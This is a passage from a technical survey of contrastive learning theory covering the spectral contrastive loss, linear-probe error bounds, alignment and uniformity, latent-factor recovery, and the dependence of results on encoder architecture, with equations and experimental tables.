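$$L_{\text{spec}}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\big)^2\Big].$$

A program can estimate both averages from a batch without access to the graph. Like InfoNCE, the loss rewards similarity between positives and penalises similarity between negatives, but it uses squares where InfoNCE uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

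For the four views and $d = 2$, the minimiser maps views 1 and 2 to $(1, \sqrt{0.8})$ and views 3 and 4 to $(1, -\sqrt{0.8})$. Its loss is −1.64, compared with −1 for an encoder that sends every view to $(1, 0)$. The dot product within a class is 1.8, the average of the two density ratios there (2 and 1.6). The dot product between classes is 0.2, which equals the density ratio exactly.

The rotation doesn't hurt a linear probe, because the probe's weights can undo it. The factor $\sqrt{p(x)}$ is also harmless, because it multiplies all the class scores of a view by the same positive number, so the same class still scores highest.

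### A guarantee for the linear probe

How accurate is a probe on these features? HaoChen and colleagues bound its error with two properties of the graph.

One property is how well a single view identifies the label of its photograph. Let $\alpha$ be the lowest error of any classifier that guesses the label from one random view. If that classifier's guesses for the two views of a photograph differ, at least one is wrong, so they differ with probability at most $2\alpha$.

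The other property is how well connected the graph is. The conductance of a set of views is the probability that a random view in the set has a partner outside it. For any split of all the views into $j$ groups, one can find the highest conductance among the groups. The connectivity $\phi_j$ is the smallest this maximum can be over all possible splits. In a graph with three natural clusters, $\phi_3$ is near zero because each cluster can be its own group, while $\phi_4$ is larger because making four groups requires dividing a cluster.

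For $d \ge 2C$, and a class of encoders that includes a minimiser of the spectral loss, the probe's error is at most

$$c\,\log d\;\frac{\alpha}{\phi_{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}^2},$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. The error is small if views reveal the label and if $d$ is more than twice the number of clusters. The clusters do not have to match the classes. If each breed of dog forms its own cluster, the same encoder supports a task that names breeds and a task that only separates dogs from cats.

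The proof, for two classes, follows a function $g$ that equals 1 where the best single-view classifier guesses the first class and 0 elsewhere. Expand it in eigenfunctions, scaled so that each has mean square 1, and let $c_i = \mathbb{E}[g(x)\psi_i(x)]$ be the coefficients. Because a step along the graph multiplies $\psi_i$ by $\gamma_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big] = 2\sum_i (1-\gamma_i)\,c_i^2.$$

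The left-hand side is the probability of disagreement, which is at most $2\alpha$. A linear function of the first $d$ eigenfunctions can reproduce everything in $g$ except the later terms, and their total size is

$$\sum_{i>d} c_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma_{d+1}}.$$

This is a mean squared error. A prediction on the wrong side of 1/2 has a squared error of at least 1/4, so the probe and $g$ disagree on a fraction of views that is at most four times the mean squared error. Finally, a version of Cheeger's inequality from graph theory bounds $1-\gamma_{d+1}$ from below by a multiple of $\phi_{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}^2/\log d$.

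That last step can make the bound much looser. To find $\alpha$ for the four views, we can treat the six latent classes that reproduce the table as six photographs with two equally likely views each. The four mixed photographs have a total probability of 0.2, and each always has one view that suggests the wrong class, so $\alpha = 0.1$. With $d = 2$, the eigenvalue bound gives a squared error of at most $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, and the true value is zero. The final theorem requires $d \ge 4$, and $\phi_2 = 0.1$, so $\alpha/\phi_2^2 = 10$. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem is vacuous here unless $c$ is very small.

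The randomly repainted cars of the last section satisfy the redundancy conditions, but their $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee.

### Chains instead of independent pairs

The spectral proof does not need the conditional independence that Arora and colleagues assume, because it never averages over the positive example. It uses the positive pairs only to show that a good labelling changes little along the graph's edges and that few other functions change as little.

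HaoChen and colleagues compare the two assumptions using a walk that repeatedly moves from a view to a random partner. The latent-class model requires that, after one step, the walk's position depend on the starting view only through its class. The spectral theorem roughly requires the position's dependence on the other details of the starting view to fade before its dependence on the class, however many steps that takes.

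In the four-view example, a walk that starts at view 1 has a probability of 0.5 of being at view 1 after one step and 0.4 of being at view 2. After two steps the probabilities are 0.415 and 0.405, so the walk's position is almost no help in telling which of the two views it started from, but the walk is still in its original class 82% of the time. Similarly, photographs of two very different French bulldogs may have no view in common, but a sequence of photographs of other bulldogs, each similar to the next, can connect them.

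In *Chaos is a Ladder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to InfoNCE. They connect two photographs if both can be augmented into exactly the same view, which they call augmentation overlap. They then assume that the photographs in each class form a connected graph, that the two members of a positive pair always belong to the same class, and that the best encoder maps them to the same point. Connected photographs share a view, so the encoder maps them to the same point, and because each class is connected, it maps the whole class to one point.

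For an encoder of this kind, which maps each class to a single point, the surrogate gap closes as $k$ grows. Wang and colleagues show that, at $\tau = 1$, the mean classifier's loss on all $C$ classes differs from $L(f) + \log(C/k)$ by order $1/\sqrt k$. By contrast, Bao and colleagues' upper and lower bounds never meet. For other encoders, the spread within classes adds an error term to the bound.

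The assumption about the best encoder is the hardest to accept. Suppose that each of the four views is paired with itself 90% of the time and with the other view of its class 10% of the time, so that each class is connected and no pair crosses between classes. Yet with $\tau = 1$ and unlimited negatives, placing each class at a single point, opposite the other class, does not minimise InfoNCE. The loss is 0.12 nats lower for an encoder that puts views 1 and 2 at right angles, views 3 and 4 at right angles, and views of different classes 120° apart. A linear classifier still separates the classes perfectly, so the conclusion about accuracy still holds, but not for the reason given in the proof.

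The assumption that pairs never cross is also fragile. In the original four-view example, 10% of pairs cross, so perfect alignment would send all four views to the same point. The theorem of HaoChen and colleagues allows such crossings, but they weaken its bound through $\alpha$.

### Finite samples and experiments

For a finite training set, HaoChen and colleagues add a Rademacher term for the unlabelled photographs and one for the labelled examples that train the probe. They argue that the required number of photographs is polynomial in all the relevant quantities, growing with the sixth power of the number of clusters, the inverse fourth power of the connectivity and the inverse square of the target error. With ten clusters, a connectivity of 0.1, a target error of 10% and every other factor set to 1, that is a trillion photographs.

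Their introduction says that the number of labelled examples needs to grow only linearly with $d$. The theorem gives a weaker result, because its labelled term also contains a limit on the size of the classifier's weights, which grows with $d$. The number of labels needed is then cubic in $d$. For ten classes and $d = 42$, the smallest dimension the theorem allows, a 10% error would require about three billion labels if the unspecified constant is 1.

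The loss works well in practice. In the 2021 experiments, the probe reached the following accuracies after 800 passes through the data. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet, and SimSiam is a method that doesn't use negatives.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 90.6% | 63.9% | 48.1% |
| SimSiam | 91.4% | 65.9% | 46.8% |
| Spectral contrastive loss | 92.1% | 66.2% | 49.9% |

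On full ImageNet, after 100 passes and with batches of only 384 photographs, the spectral loss reached 67.0%, between SimCLR's 66.5% and SimSiam's 68.1%.

HaoChen and colleagues departed slightly from the theory by scaling every output vector of these networks to a fixed length. They reported the best of three lengths for each dataset. The length mattered a great deal on Tiny-ImageNet, where unit vectors reached only 40.8%, probably because the dot product of unit vectors cannot exceed 1, while the density ratios it has to match are much larger than 1 for views that often occur together.

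### Is InfoNCE spectral clustering too?

Few practitioners use the spectral loss, so its guarantee would matter more if it covered InfoNCE. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) claim in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* that contrastive learning with InfoNCE is exactly equivalent to spectral clustering. They consider $N$ objects with embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and let $\pi_{ij}$ be the probability that object $j$ is the positive for anchor $i$. For each anchor, InfoNCE is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the softmax probabilities.

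For unit vectors, the exponentiated similarity is proportional to a Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/2\tau}$. Taking the logarithm splits the loss into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\|z_i-z_j\|^2 \;+\; \sum_i \log\sum_{j\ne i} e^{-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/2\tau}.$$

The first term pulls positive pairs together, and spectral clustering minimises the same sum, apart from the constant. The second pushes all the embeddings apart.

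The algebra is correct, but the equivalence depends on how spectral clustering is defined. Ordinary spectral clustering prevents collapse by requiring the coordinates to be uncorrelated and of equal size, and this constraint makes eigenvectors the solution. Tan and colleagues define spectral clustering as minimising the attraction term plus any regularising term. Every objective fits that definition, since we can always choose the regularising term to be the objective minus the attraction. The theorem does not show that the solution consists of eigenvectors when the regularising term is InfoNCE's repulsion term.

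The four views show how much the regularising term matters. With unlimited negatives and enough dimensions, the InfoNCE optimum at $\tau = 1$ puts views of the same class 25° apart and views of different classes 162° apart. At $\tau = 0.2$ the angles are 17° and 57°. Spectral clustering has no temperature, so it gives one answer for the graph, which is the same in both cases. Both InfoNCE solutions reflect the same clusters as spectral clustering and keep the classes linearly separable, but their coordinates differ from the spectral ones.

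Tan and colleagues used their theory to motivate other kernels. Combining a Gaussian kernel with one based on unsquared distance raised SimCLR's accuracy from 66.3% to 68.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.6% to 91.7% on CIFAR-10. But with unsquared distances, the attraction term is no longer the one that spectral clustering minimises, so the improvement, though useful, is not evidence for the equivalence.

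Tan and colleagues also extend the theorem to CLIP, whose graph joins images to captions. If every image has its own caption, the graph consists of isolated pairs and has no larger clusters. They acknowledge this problem and suggest that the prior knowledge in CLIP's encoders groups the pairs by meaning.

In *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) link several training losses to older methods that map a dataset using the relations between its items. They match VICReg to Laplacian eigenmaps, which keep related items close together, and Barlow Twins to canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated features of two sets of measurements. They connect SimCLR with ISOMAP, which tries to preserve distances across the whole dataset.

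In this framework, every loss uses the matrix of positive pairs to fix the main directions of variation across the data, but leaves the embedding free to rotate. SimCLR and Barlow Twins force the embedding to have the same rank as the matrix, while VICReg can keep additional dimensions. Balestriero and LeCun therefore recommend VICReg, with a low weight on agreement between views, when the pairs are a poor guide to the later task. Their use of "spectral" covers methods with different solutions, so their claim is weaker than the one about the spectral contrastive loss.

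### The positive-pair kernel

The density ratio gives a more exact connection. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison, 2022) treats the ratio $r(x,x')$ as a kernel, which is a similarity that equals a dot product in some space, possibly with very many dimensions. In this space, each view has one nonzero coordinate for every photograph that could have produced it, so two views with no possible source in common are at right angles.

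The spectral loss fits $f(x)^\top f(x')$ to this positive-pair kernel. InfoNCE fits $e^{f(x)^\top f(x')/\tau}$ to it, up to a constant factor for each connected component of the graph. If the model can express any kernel, both losses therefore recover the same kernel, and so does a logistic loss that classifies single pairs as real or fake.

Johnson and colleagues turn the kernel into features with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), which uses only the similarities between items to find the directions in which the data vary most. They prove that for the positive-pair kernel these directions are the eigenfunctions $\psi_i$, and the variance along each is $\gamma_i$. In the four-view example, the variances would be 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

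The top $d$ eigenfunctions are also the best possible features in a precise sense. Consider every numerical target $g$ whose values on positive pairs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in mean square. For the worst such target, the best linear prediction from the top $d$ eigenfunctions has a squared error of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma_{d+1})},$$

and no other set of $d$ features has a smaller worst case. To see why, take any $d$ features. The first $d+1$ eigenfunctions span one dimension more than these features do, so some combination of them is uncorrelated with every feature. Scale it until its mean square equals the expression above. Its eigenvalues are all at least $\gamma_{d+1}$, so it still changes slowly enough to count as a target, and the features miss it completely.

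For the four views with classes labelled +1 and −1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. With one feature, the limit is 1, which is the error of always predicting zero. With two, the limit is 0.22, but the actual error is zero because the class label is not the worst target.

This result shows that the InfoNCE objective has the right target kernel, but the guarantee applies to features that kernel PCA extracts from the exponentiated similarities. Practitioners skip kernel PCA and apply a linear probe to $f(x)$ or to the layer before the projection head. An encoder may also be unable to express this kernel, because an exponential is never zero and unit vectors make every view equally similar to itself, and the kernel need not meet either constraint.

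Johnson and colleagues measured how much such limits matter on two artificial tasks with known kernels. One used points on a grid, with overlapping rectangles standing in for photographs. The other used MNIST digits, with views made by shifting or rotating a digit and keeping a random sample of 10, 20 or 50 of its pixels. After tuning, models with different losses and kernels recovered similar eigenfunctions. Recovery got worse when they reduced the number of output dimensions, fixed the length of the vectors in a dot-product kernel, or left out an adjustable constant that SimCLR's similarity also lacks.

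Milder augmentation also made recovery harder. With more pixels in each view, more eigenvalues were close to 1 and the models found fewer of the eigenfunctions. Kernel PCA caused part of the difficulty. It had trouble even with the exact kernel because it cannot easily distinguish directions of nearly equal variance.

### Can a network represent the eigenfunctions?

The probe guarantee assumes that some network in the chosen class minimises the spectral loss. Li and Neuman (2025), in *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning*, derive this by assuming that the original data lie on a smooth, connected surface of dimension $q$ in the input space, and that augmentation adds Gaussian noise. Their graph joins augmented points less than $\varepsilon$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ now denotes a distance.

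As the number of points $n$ grows and $\varepsilon$ shrinks slowly enough, the eigenvectors of the graph converge to the eigenfunctions of a differential operator on the surface. These eigenfunctions are smooth, so a network of limited size can approximate them, and therefore the eigenvectors too. The error is proportional to $\varepsilon$, which can shrink no faster than about $n^{-1/(q+4)}$. The network's depth grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and its width with $\varepsilon^{-q}$.

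The result also applies when two classes share one surface, as two similar breeds of dog might. But the rates are slow unless $q$ is small. If $q = 20$ and the constants are 1, an error of 0.1 requires about $10^{24}$ points and a width of $10^{20}$. With as many points as ImageNet has photographs, the error would be about 0.56.

The theorem also differs from the original augmentation graph of HaoChen and colleagues, in which the same noise creates the views and sets the edge weights. Li and Neuman use much weaker noise for the views than for the weights. They compared the two choices on 4,000 points from a dumbbell-shaped surface, and the leading eigenvectors located the narrow part between the two ends with their settings but not with equal noise levels. The simulation sets the noise for the weights to $\varepsilon^2$, which is at the edge of the theorem's range because the theorem requires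 a power greater than 2. Neither the theorem nor the simulation yet covers cropping or recolouring, which can move an image a long way in pixel space.

### Measuring connectivity on real data

The guarantee depends on $\alpha$ and $\phi_j$, and nobody has a practical way to compute $\phi_j$ for a collection of photographs. $\phi_j$ describes the graph of all possible views, and a training set is a poor substitute for that graph because, as HaoChen and colleagues point out, two photographs in it almost never have an augmented view in common. If we take two views of each of 50,000 photographs and connect only the actual pairs, the graph falls into 50,000 separate pieces. Its eigenvalue of 1 occurs 50,000 times, and we can't use the graph to choose any 128 of those eigenvectors over the rest.

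HaoChen and colleagues estimate that proving the training graph resembles the full one would take exponentially many samples. They rely instead on using encoders of limited complexity, whose losses are similar on the training set and on new data. They also calculate the connectivity for artificial data in which each class is a smoothly distorted Gaussian cloud and augmentation adds noise. Each class is connected well enough to give a small error even when the noise is much weaker than the variation within a class. This result makes the assumptions plausible but does not test them on photographs.

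Wang and colleagues come closest to a test. They augment each photograph several times and measure how often a view's nearest neighbour in the encoder's output comes from a different photograph. They call this fraction the confusion ratio. The ratio before training rises with the strength of cropping, and probe accuracy is highest when that ratio is moderate. Their score is one minus the ratio after training, divided by one minus the ratio before training. As they varied the strength of cropping, this score followed probe accuracy closely for SimCLR and BYOL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (another ten-class set of photographs).

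The score is computed without labels, which is convenient for choosing augmentations. But it therefore does not show whether a confused view resembles another car or a dog, and the theory depends on that difference. The initial ratio also depends on how an untrained network happens to arrange the images.

One of the measurements counts against the proof that motivated it. With suitable augmentation, the confusion ratio fell to nearly zero during training, so a view's nearest neighbour was almost always another view of the same photograph. If training had mapped each class to a single point, photographs within a class would be indistinguishable and the ratio would be high. Luthra and colleagues likewise found that self-supervised training reduces the spread within classes only modestly.

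The spectral guarantee would fail if connectivity were very low. If the views of each photograph were connected only to one another, 50,000 photographs would form 50,000 clusters, and the theorem would require an encoder with more than 100,000 dimensions. Johnson and colleagues note that Saunshi and colleagues consider standard augmentations to be close to this extreme. If they are, something other than the graph has to explain why 128 dimensions are enough.

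## Does the loss alone determine the representation?

With unlimited negatives, the InfoNCE loss splits into two terms. One is lower when positive pairs are closer together, and the other is lower when representations are spread more evenly over the sphere. Many encoders can make both terms small, and some of them are useless for classification. Whether the loss differs between useful and useless encoders depends on how the positive pairs link different items and on which functions the encoder can compute.

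### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, derived the split. Subtracting $\log k$ from the InfoNCE loss on one tuple gives

$$-\frac{f(x)^\top f(x^+)}{\tau} + \log\left(\frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau}}{k} + \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k e^{f(x)^\top f(x_j^-)/\tau}\right).$$

As $k$ grows, the first term in the brackets vanishes. By the law of large numbers, the average over negatives approaches its expected value. Averaging over tuples then gives

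$$L(f) - \log k \;\to\; -\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}\Big].$$

This limit equals $1/\tau$ times the target that Li and colleagues used for their sample bounds. Wang and Isola showed that the difference from the limit is at most of order $1/\sqrt k$, and Whiteley improved the rate to $1/k$.

The first term is lowest when the encoder maps both views of every pair to the same point, which Wang and Isola call perfect alignment. The second is lowest when the representations cover the sphere evenly, which they call perfect uniformity. Uniformity depends on the exponential, because a loss that penalised only the average similarity between random views would be just as low if half the representations were at one point and half at the opposite point.

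No encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite set of photographs. Perfect alignment sends all views of a photograph to one point, so 50,000 photographs occupy at most 50,000 points, which cannot cover a sphere evenly.

Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10 and found that the most accurate ones scored well on both properties. They also took an encoder trained at a poor temperature and trained it further. Accuracy fell when they improved only one property and rose when they improved both. Training directly on simple measures of the two properties, without InfoNCE, gave 81.2% accuracy on STL-10, compared with 80.5% for the best InfoNCE encoder. It did worse than InfoNCE at classifying film reviews, with 73.8% accuracy compared with 77.5%.

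Neither property refers to classes. An encoder can have both and still classify no better than chance, so connecting them to useful features requires a further assumption.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

One such assumption concerns how the data arise. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, suppose that each input has hidden factors, such as an object's position and the direction of the light. These factors form a point $z$ on a sphere, with every point equally likely. An unknown function $g$ turns $z$ into the input and never gives two points the same input. The partner's factors $\tilde z$ follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere centred on $z$:

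$$p(\tilde z\mid z) \propto e^{\kappa\, z^\top \tilde z}.$$

A larger $\kappa$ keeps partners closer together. Now let $h(z) = f(g(z))$ be the representation of the input with factors $z$. The encoder also defines a distribution over partners,

$$q(\tilde z\mid z) = \frac{e^{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau}}{\int e^{h(z)^\top h(z')/\tau}\,dz'}.$$

Because the factors are uniform, the uniformity term is the logarithm of this denominator, up to a constant. The limiting loss is therefore the cross-entropy between $p$ and $q$, which is lowest when the two distributions agree. If $\kappa = 1/\tau$, agreement means that $h(z)^\top h(\tilde z) = z^\top\tilde z$ for every pair of points. The map $h$ then preserves all dot products on the sphere, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

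The encoder thus recovers the factors up to a rotation. A linear probe can undo this rotation and recover any factor, although a single coordinate of the representation may mix several.

In a test with ten factors and a random neural network as $g$, linear regression on the learned representation explained 99.4% of the variance in the factors. The figure was 99.7% for a network trained on the factors and 67.0% for the raw inputs. The explained variance stayed above 98% when Zimmermann and colleagues changed the shape of either distribution. It fell sharply once the factors varied less overall than within a positive pair, because positive pairs then looked like random ones.

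In all these tests, every factor can change between views. The proof also requires this, because the loss determines the dot product of two points only if they can occur as a pair.

### When augmentation changes only some factors

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors into content, which both views share, and style, which may differ between them. For example, recolouring a photograph of a dog changes the colour of its coat, which is style, but not its breed, which is content. Each augmentation can change a different subset of the style factors. Content and style may be statistically dependent, and content may influence style, as when a dog's breed affects the colour of its coat.

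"Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style" proves that an encoder that aligns the views and keeps the entropy of its output high, as InfoNCE does with many negatives, recovers the content (what the augmentations leave unchanged) up to an invertible map and discards the style (what they change). This supports the idea that the choice of augmentations determines what the encoder keeps, but recovery up to an invertible map is a much weaker guarantee than recovery up to a rotation.

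Suppose the content is a point on a globe, and one encoder reproduces the globe exactly. A second encoder rotates each circle of latitude about the globe's axis by an angle that depends on the latitude. It still maps both views of an item to the same point, because they have the same content, and the points still cover the globe evenly, because the rotation preserves areas. The two encoders therefore have the same limiting loss. But if the label is whether the content lies in the eastern or western half, a linear classifier is always right on the first encoder's output, while its accuracy on the second's approaches 50% as the angle changes faster with latitude.

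### The diversity condition

*The Loss Is Not Enough* examines what happens to Zimmermann and colleagues' result when some factors never change. The paper defines a diversity condition. For almost every anchor $z$ and every region $A$ of the factor space,

$$P(\tilde z\in A\mid z) = 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad P(z\in A)=0.$$

This condition means that the anchor's partner must have some chance, however small, of landing in any region where items occur. A von Mises–Fisher distribution satisfies it because its density is positive everywhere. Ordinary augmentation doesn't, because it would occasionally have to turn an image of a dog into an image of a car. Theories based on classes rely on nearly the opposite condition. Wang and colleagues assume that positive pairs never cross between classes, and in the spectral theory such crossings weaken the guarantee.

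When the condition fails, a faithful map no longer has the lowest loss. Suppose the factors are points on a globe, and partners always share a latitude but may differ in longitude. An anchor at $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and a partner at $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, where the first coordinate is the height, have a dot product of 0.36. Halving the last two coordinates and rescaling both vectors to unit length moves the points towards the nearer pole and raises their dot product to 0.69.

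This distortion improves alignment but spreads the points less evenly. A slight distortion improves alignment in proportion to its size but raises the uniformity term by much less, because the faithful map is perfectly uniform and so already minimizes that term. Some slightly distorted map therefore has a lower loss than every rotation.

The best encoder may be much more distorted than this. In the experiments, the factors lay on a sphere in three-dimensional space, and the temperature was 0.3. When pairs varied in every direction, a generic network recovered the factors with an $R^2$ (the fraction of variance that linear regression explains) of at least 0.99. The table gives the results when the first factor was always the same in both views. The structured encoders had an architecture designed to invert the process that generated the data.

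| How the inputs arise from the factors | Generic network: $R^2$ | Loss | Structured encoder: $R^2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.06 | 5.71 | 0.99 | 6.06 |
| Linear map to seven dimensions | 0.05 | 5.71 | 0.99 | 6.04 |
| Separate rotations of slices of the sphere | 0.25 | 5.85 | 0.88 | 6.22 |
| Spiral twist | 0.72 | 5.95 | 1.00 | 6.08 |

The generic networks had lower losses but recovered the factors less well. With batches of 2,000, the limiting formula gives a loss of about 5.70 for a perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform encoder. The networks in the first two rows came within 0.01 of this value, so they must have kept almost nothing except the shared factor. A single factor can cover a sphere almost evenly if its values wind around the sphere like thread around a ball. Such an encoder retains the content, as von Kügelgen and colleagues' theory predicts, but linear regression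 cannot recover it.

The same formula gives a loss of 6.08 for an exactly faithful map. The structured encoders in the first two rows ended slightly below that, and their dot products were off by about 0.05 on average, which is the mild distortion that the theorem predicts.

Fixing even a small share of the factors can prevent recovery. With ten dimensions and a linear map, $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.02 when one dimension stayed fixed.

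### What the corrected loss restores

The problem arises because the positives come from one circle of latitude while the negatives come from the whole globe. *The Loss Is Not Enough* therefore studies a corrected loss that draws the negatives from the anchor's own circle. When $\kappa = 1/\tau$, every rotation of the globe now minimises the loss.

With the correction, the faithful map minimizes the loss, but so do other maps. The twist described above leaves all dot products within a circle of latitude unchanged, so it has the same corrected loss as the faithful map.

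With the corrected loss, the generic network's $R^2$ was between 0.60 and 0.65 for every generating process. This was a large improvement for all of them except the spiral, where $R^2$ fell from 0.72. The correction lowered the structured encoders' $R^2$ to between 0.57 and 0.71. The correction is also hard to apply to real data because nobody knows which factors an augmentation leaves unchanged. The proposed substitute uses additional views of the anchor as negatives, so it no longer compares different items.

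### Two encoders with the same loss

Saunshi and colleagues make a more general argument that doesn't assume spheres or hidden factors. It applies when the augmentations of different items never overlap, so each view can come from only one item.

A small version of their artificial task has four equally likely items, each consisting of two numbers that are either +1 or −1. The first number, $x_1$, is the label. Augmentation leaves $x_1$ alone and multiplies the second number, $x_2$, by a random factor between 0 and 1. The view $(1, -0.3)$ can only have come from the item $(1, -1)$. Now compare two encoders:

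$$f_A(x) = \frac{\big(x_1,\ \mathrm{sign}(x_2)\big)}{\sqrt2}, \qquad f_B(x) = \frac{\big(x_1\,\mathrm{sign}(x_2),\ \mathrm{sign}(x_2)\big)}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both $f_A$ and $f_B$ send all views of an item to one corner of a square, and both use all four corners. They therefore have the same contrastive loss for every temperature and number of negatives. With $f_A$, items with the same label occupy neighbouring corners, so a linear classifier can label every item correctly. With $f_B$, they occupy opposite corners, so no line classifies more than three of the four corners correctly, and a line through the centre classifies only two correctly.

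When views overlap, the loss can distinguish such arrangements. If the views in the four-view example occupy the corners of a square in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the average dot product of a positive pair is 0.45. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, which puts views of the same class at opposite corners, it is 0.10. Uniformity is the same in both cases, so at $\tau = 1$ the limiting loss is 0.35 nats lower for the first arrangement.

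If views of different photographs never overlap, the same trick works on any collection of equally likely photographs. Shuffling the collection assigns each photograph a substitute. Given a view, a new encoder can identify the original photograph, apply the same crop and colour change to its substitute, and output the best encoder's representation of the result. Shuffling does not change how often any combination of representations occurs, so the loss stays the same, but the labels are now scattered at random among the representations.

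A linear classifier does little better than chance on random labels when there are many more photographs than dimensions. For $N$ photographs in two equal classes and representations with $d$ dimensions, Saunshi and colleagues prove that some encoder has the lowest possible loss, yet a linear classifier using its representations has an error of at least $1/2 - O(\sqrt{d\log N/N})$. With 50,000 photographs and 128 dimensions, counting the labellings that a linear classifier can produce shows that its accuracy is below 60% for almost every random labelling.

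This makes a guarantee vacuous if it bounds the downstream error using only the augmentations, the labels, the dimension and the contrastive loss. These are the same for the best encoder and its shuffled version, so the bound cannot be much below 50%. A useful guarantee must also depend on which encoders the architecture can express or on which of them training finds.

### Do real augmentations overlap?

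Saunshi and colleagues tested whether photographs are close to this extreme by training a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in a class a view came from. Its accuracy on new views exceeded 99.5%, even with SimCLR's full set of augmentations.

They also prove that if the best guess of the source photograph is wrong with probability $\iota$, then the eigenvalues of the augmentation graph satisfy

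$$1-\gamma_{d+1} \;\le\; \frac{2\iota}{1-d/N}.$$

For $\iota = 0.005$ and $d$ much smaller than $N$, the right-hand side is about 0.01. The unrestricted spectral bound on the probe's squared error, $\alpha/(1-\gamma_{d+1})$, is then at least about $100\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is the lowest error in guessing a photograph's label from one view, which is at most $\iota$ because recognising the photograph also gives its label. The bound can still be useful if views that resemble another photograph nearly always resemble one of the same class. The test could not measure how often this happens because it compared photographs only within a class.

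It also covered only the photographs in the training set. The full population contains more near-duplicates, so its views might overlap more.

### The same loss with different architectures

Saunshi and colleagues then compared architectures on CIFAR-10. With all of SimCLR's augmentations, a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network of fully connected layers applied to image patches) had similar accuracy at similar losses. The differences were larger without cropping and flipping.

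Differences between architectures were largest when Saunshi and colleagues added to each photograph a few pixels that identified it and survived augmentation. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer used these pixels to reach a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet, but their downstream accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet ignored the pixels and remained accurate. The losses were measured on unseen data, so overfitting cannot explain the difference.

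Even with full augmentation, where results are similar, a low contrastive loss alone does not guarantee good accuracy. Saunshi and colleagues deliberately trained a slightly modified ResNet against the labels and found an encoder with a low contrastive loss and poor accuracy under the same augmentations. Ordinary training avoids such encoders for reasons that the loss does not capture.

The simplest model, which averaged the embeddings of an article's words, was the best at classifying news articles into four topics. It reached about 90% accuracy, although its contrastive loss was somewhat higher than the other models' losses. When each view was randomly either the first or second half of an article, a transformer and a recurrent network both reached low losses but classified poorly. Adding the full article as a third possible view fixed this for both models. Overlap between the views of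 different articles doesn't easily explain the improvement, because a full article identifies its source more clearly than a half does.

In 2026, *The Loss Is Not Enough* again used CIFAR-10, comparing a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a fully connected network, each with about 11 million weights. The ResNet was the most accurate and the fully connected network the least accurate under every set of augmentations, and the gap between them widened without cropping. This agrees with the earlier results but is weak evidence for the diversity condition, because nobody knows the true factors of a photograph and a convolutional network would probably also have an advantage if all three networks were trained on labels.

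### Adding the encoder class to the spectral theory

In the small task above, an unrestricted encoder with one output could use $x_1$, $\mathrm{sign}(x_2)$ or their product, because none of them changes between views. A linear encoder can use only $x_1$, because the size of $x_2$ changes between views. This restriction therefore removes the bad solutions. In Saunshi and colleagues' larger version of the task, a linear encoder had a higher contrastive loss than a two-layer network (5.134 against 5.039) but was 99.5% accurate.

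HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, turn this observation into a general theorem. They use a relative of the spectral contrastive loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2\big] + \lambda\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x)^\top] - I\big\|_F^2,$$

whose second term keeps the features uncorrelated and of equal size. Instead of counting all the clusters in the augmentation graph, they count only those that the encoder can separate.

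Suppose that the views divide into $r$ sets, that the label is constant on each set, and that a positive pair crosses between sets with probability at most $q$. The theorem requires the encoder class to contain a function that identifies each view's set exactly. It also requires that no function in the class can split a set cheaply. For every linear function $g$ of an encoder's output and every set $S$,

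$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\big]} \;\ge\; \beta.$$

The numerator averages over positive pairs inside $S$, and the denominator over independent views in $S$. The ratio is zero if $g$ separates two unconnected parts of the set. If $d = r$ and $\lambda$ is large enough, some linear probe has a squared error of at most

$$\frac{q}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-q},$$

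where $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the probabilities of the largest and smallest sets.

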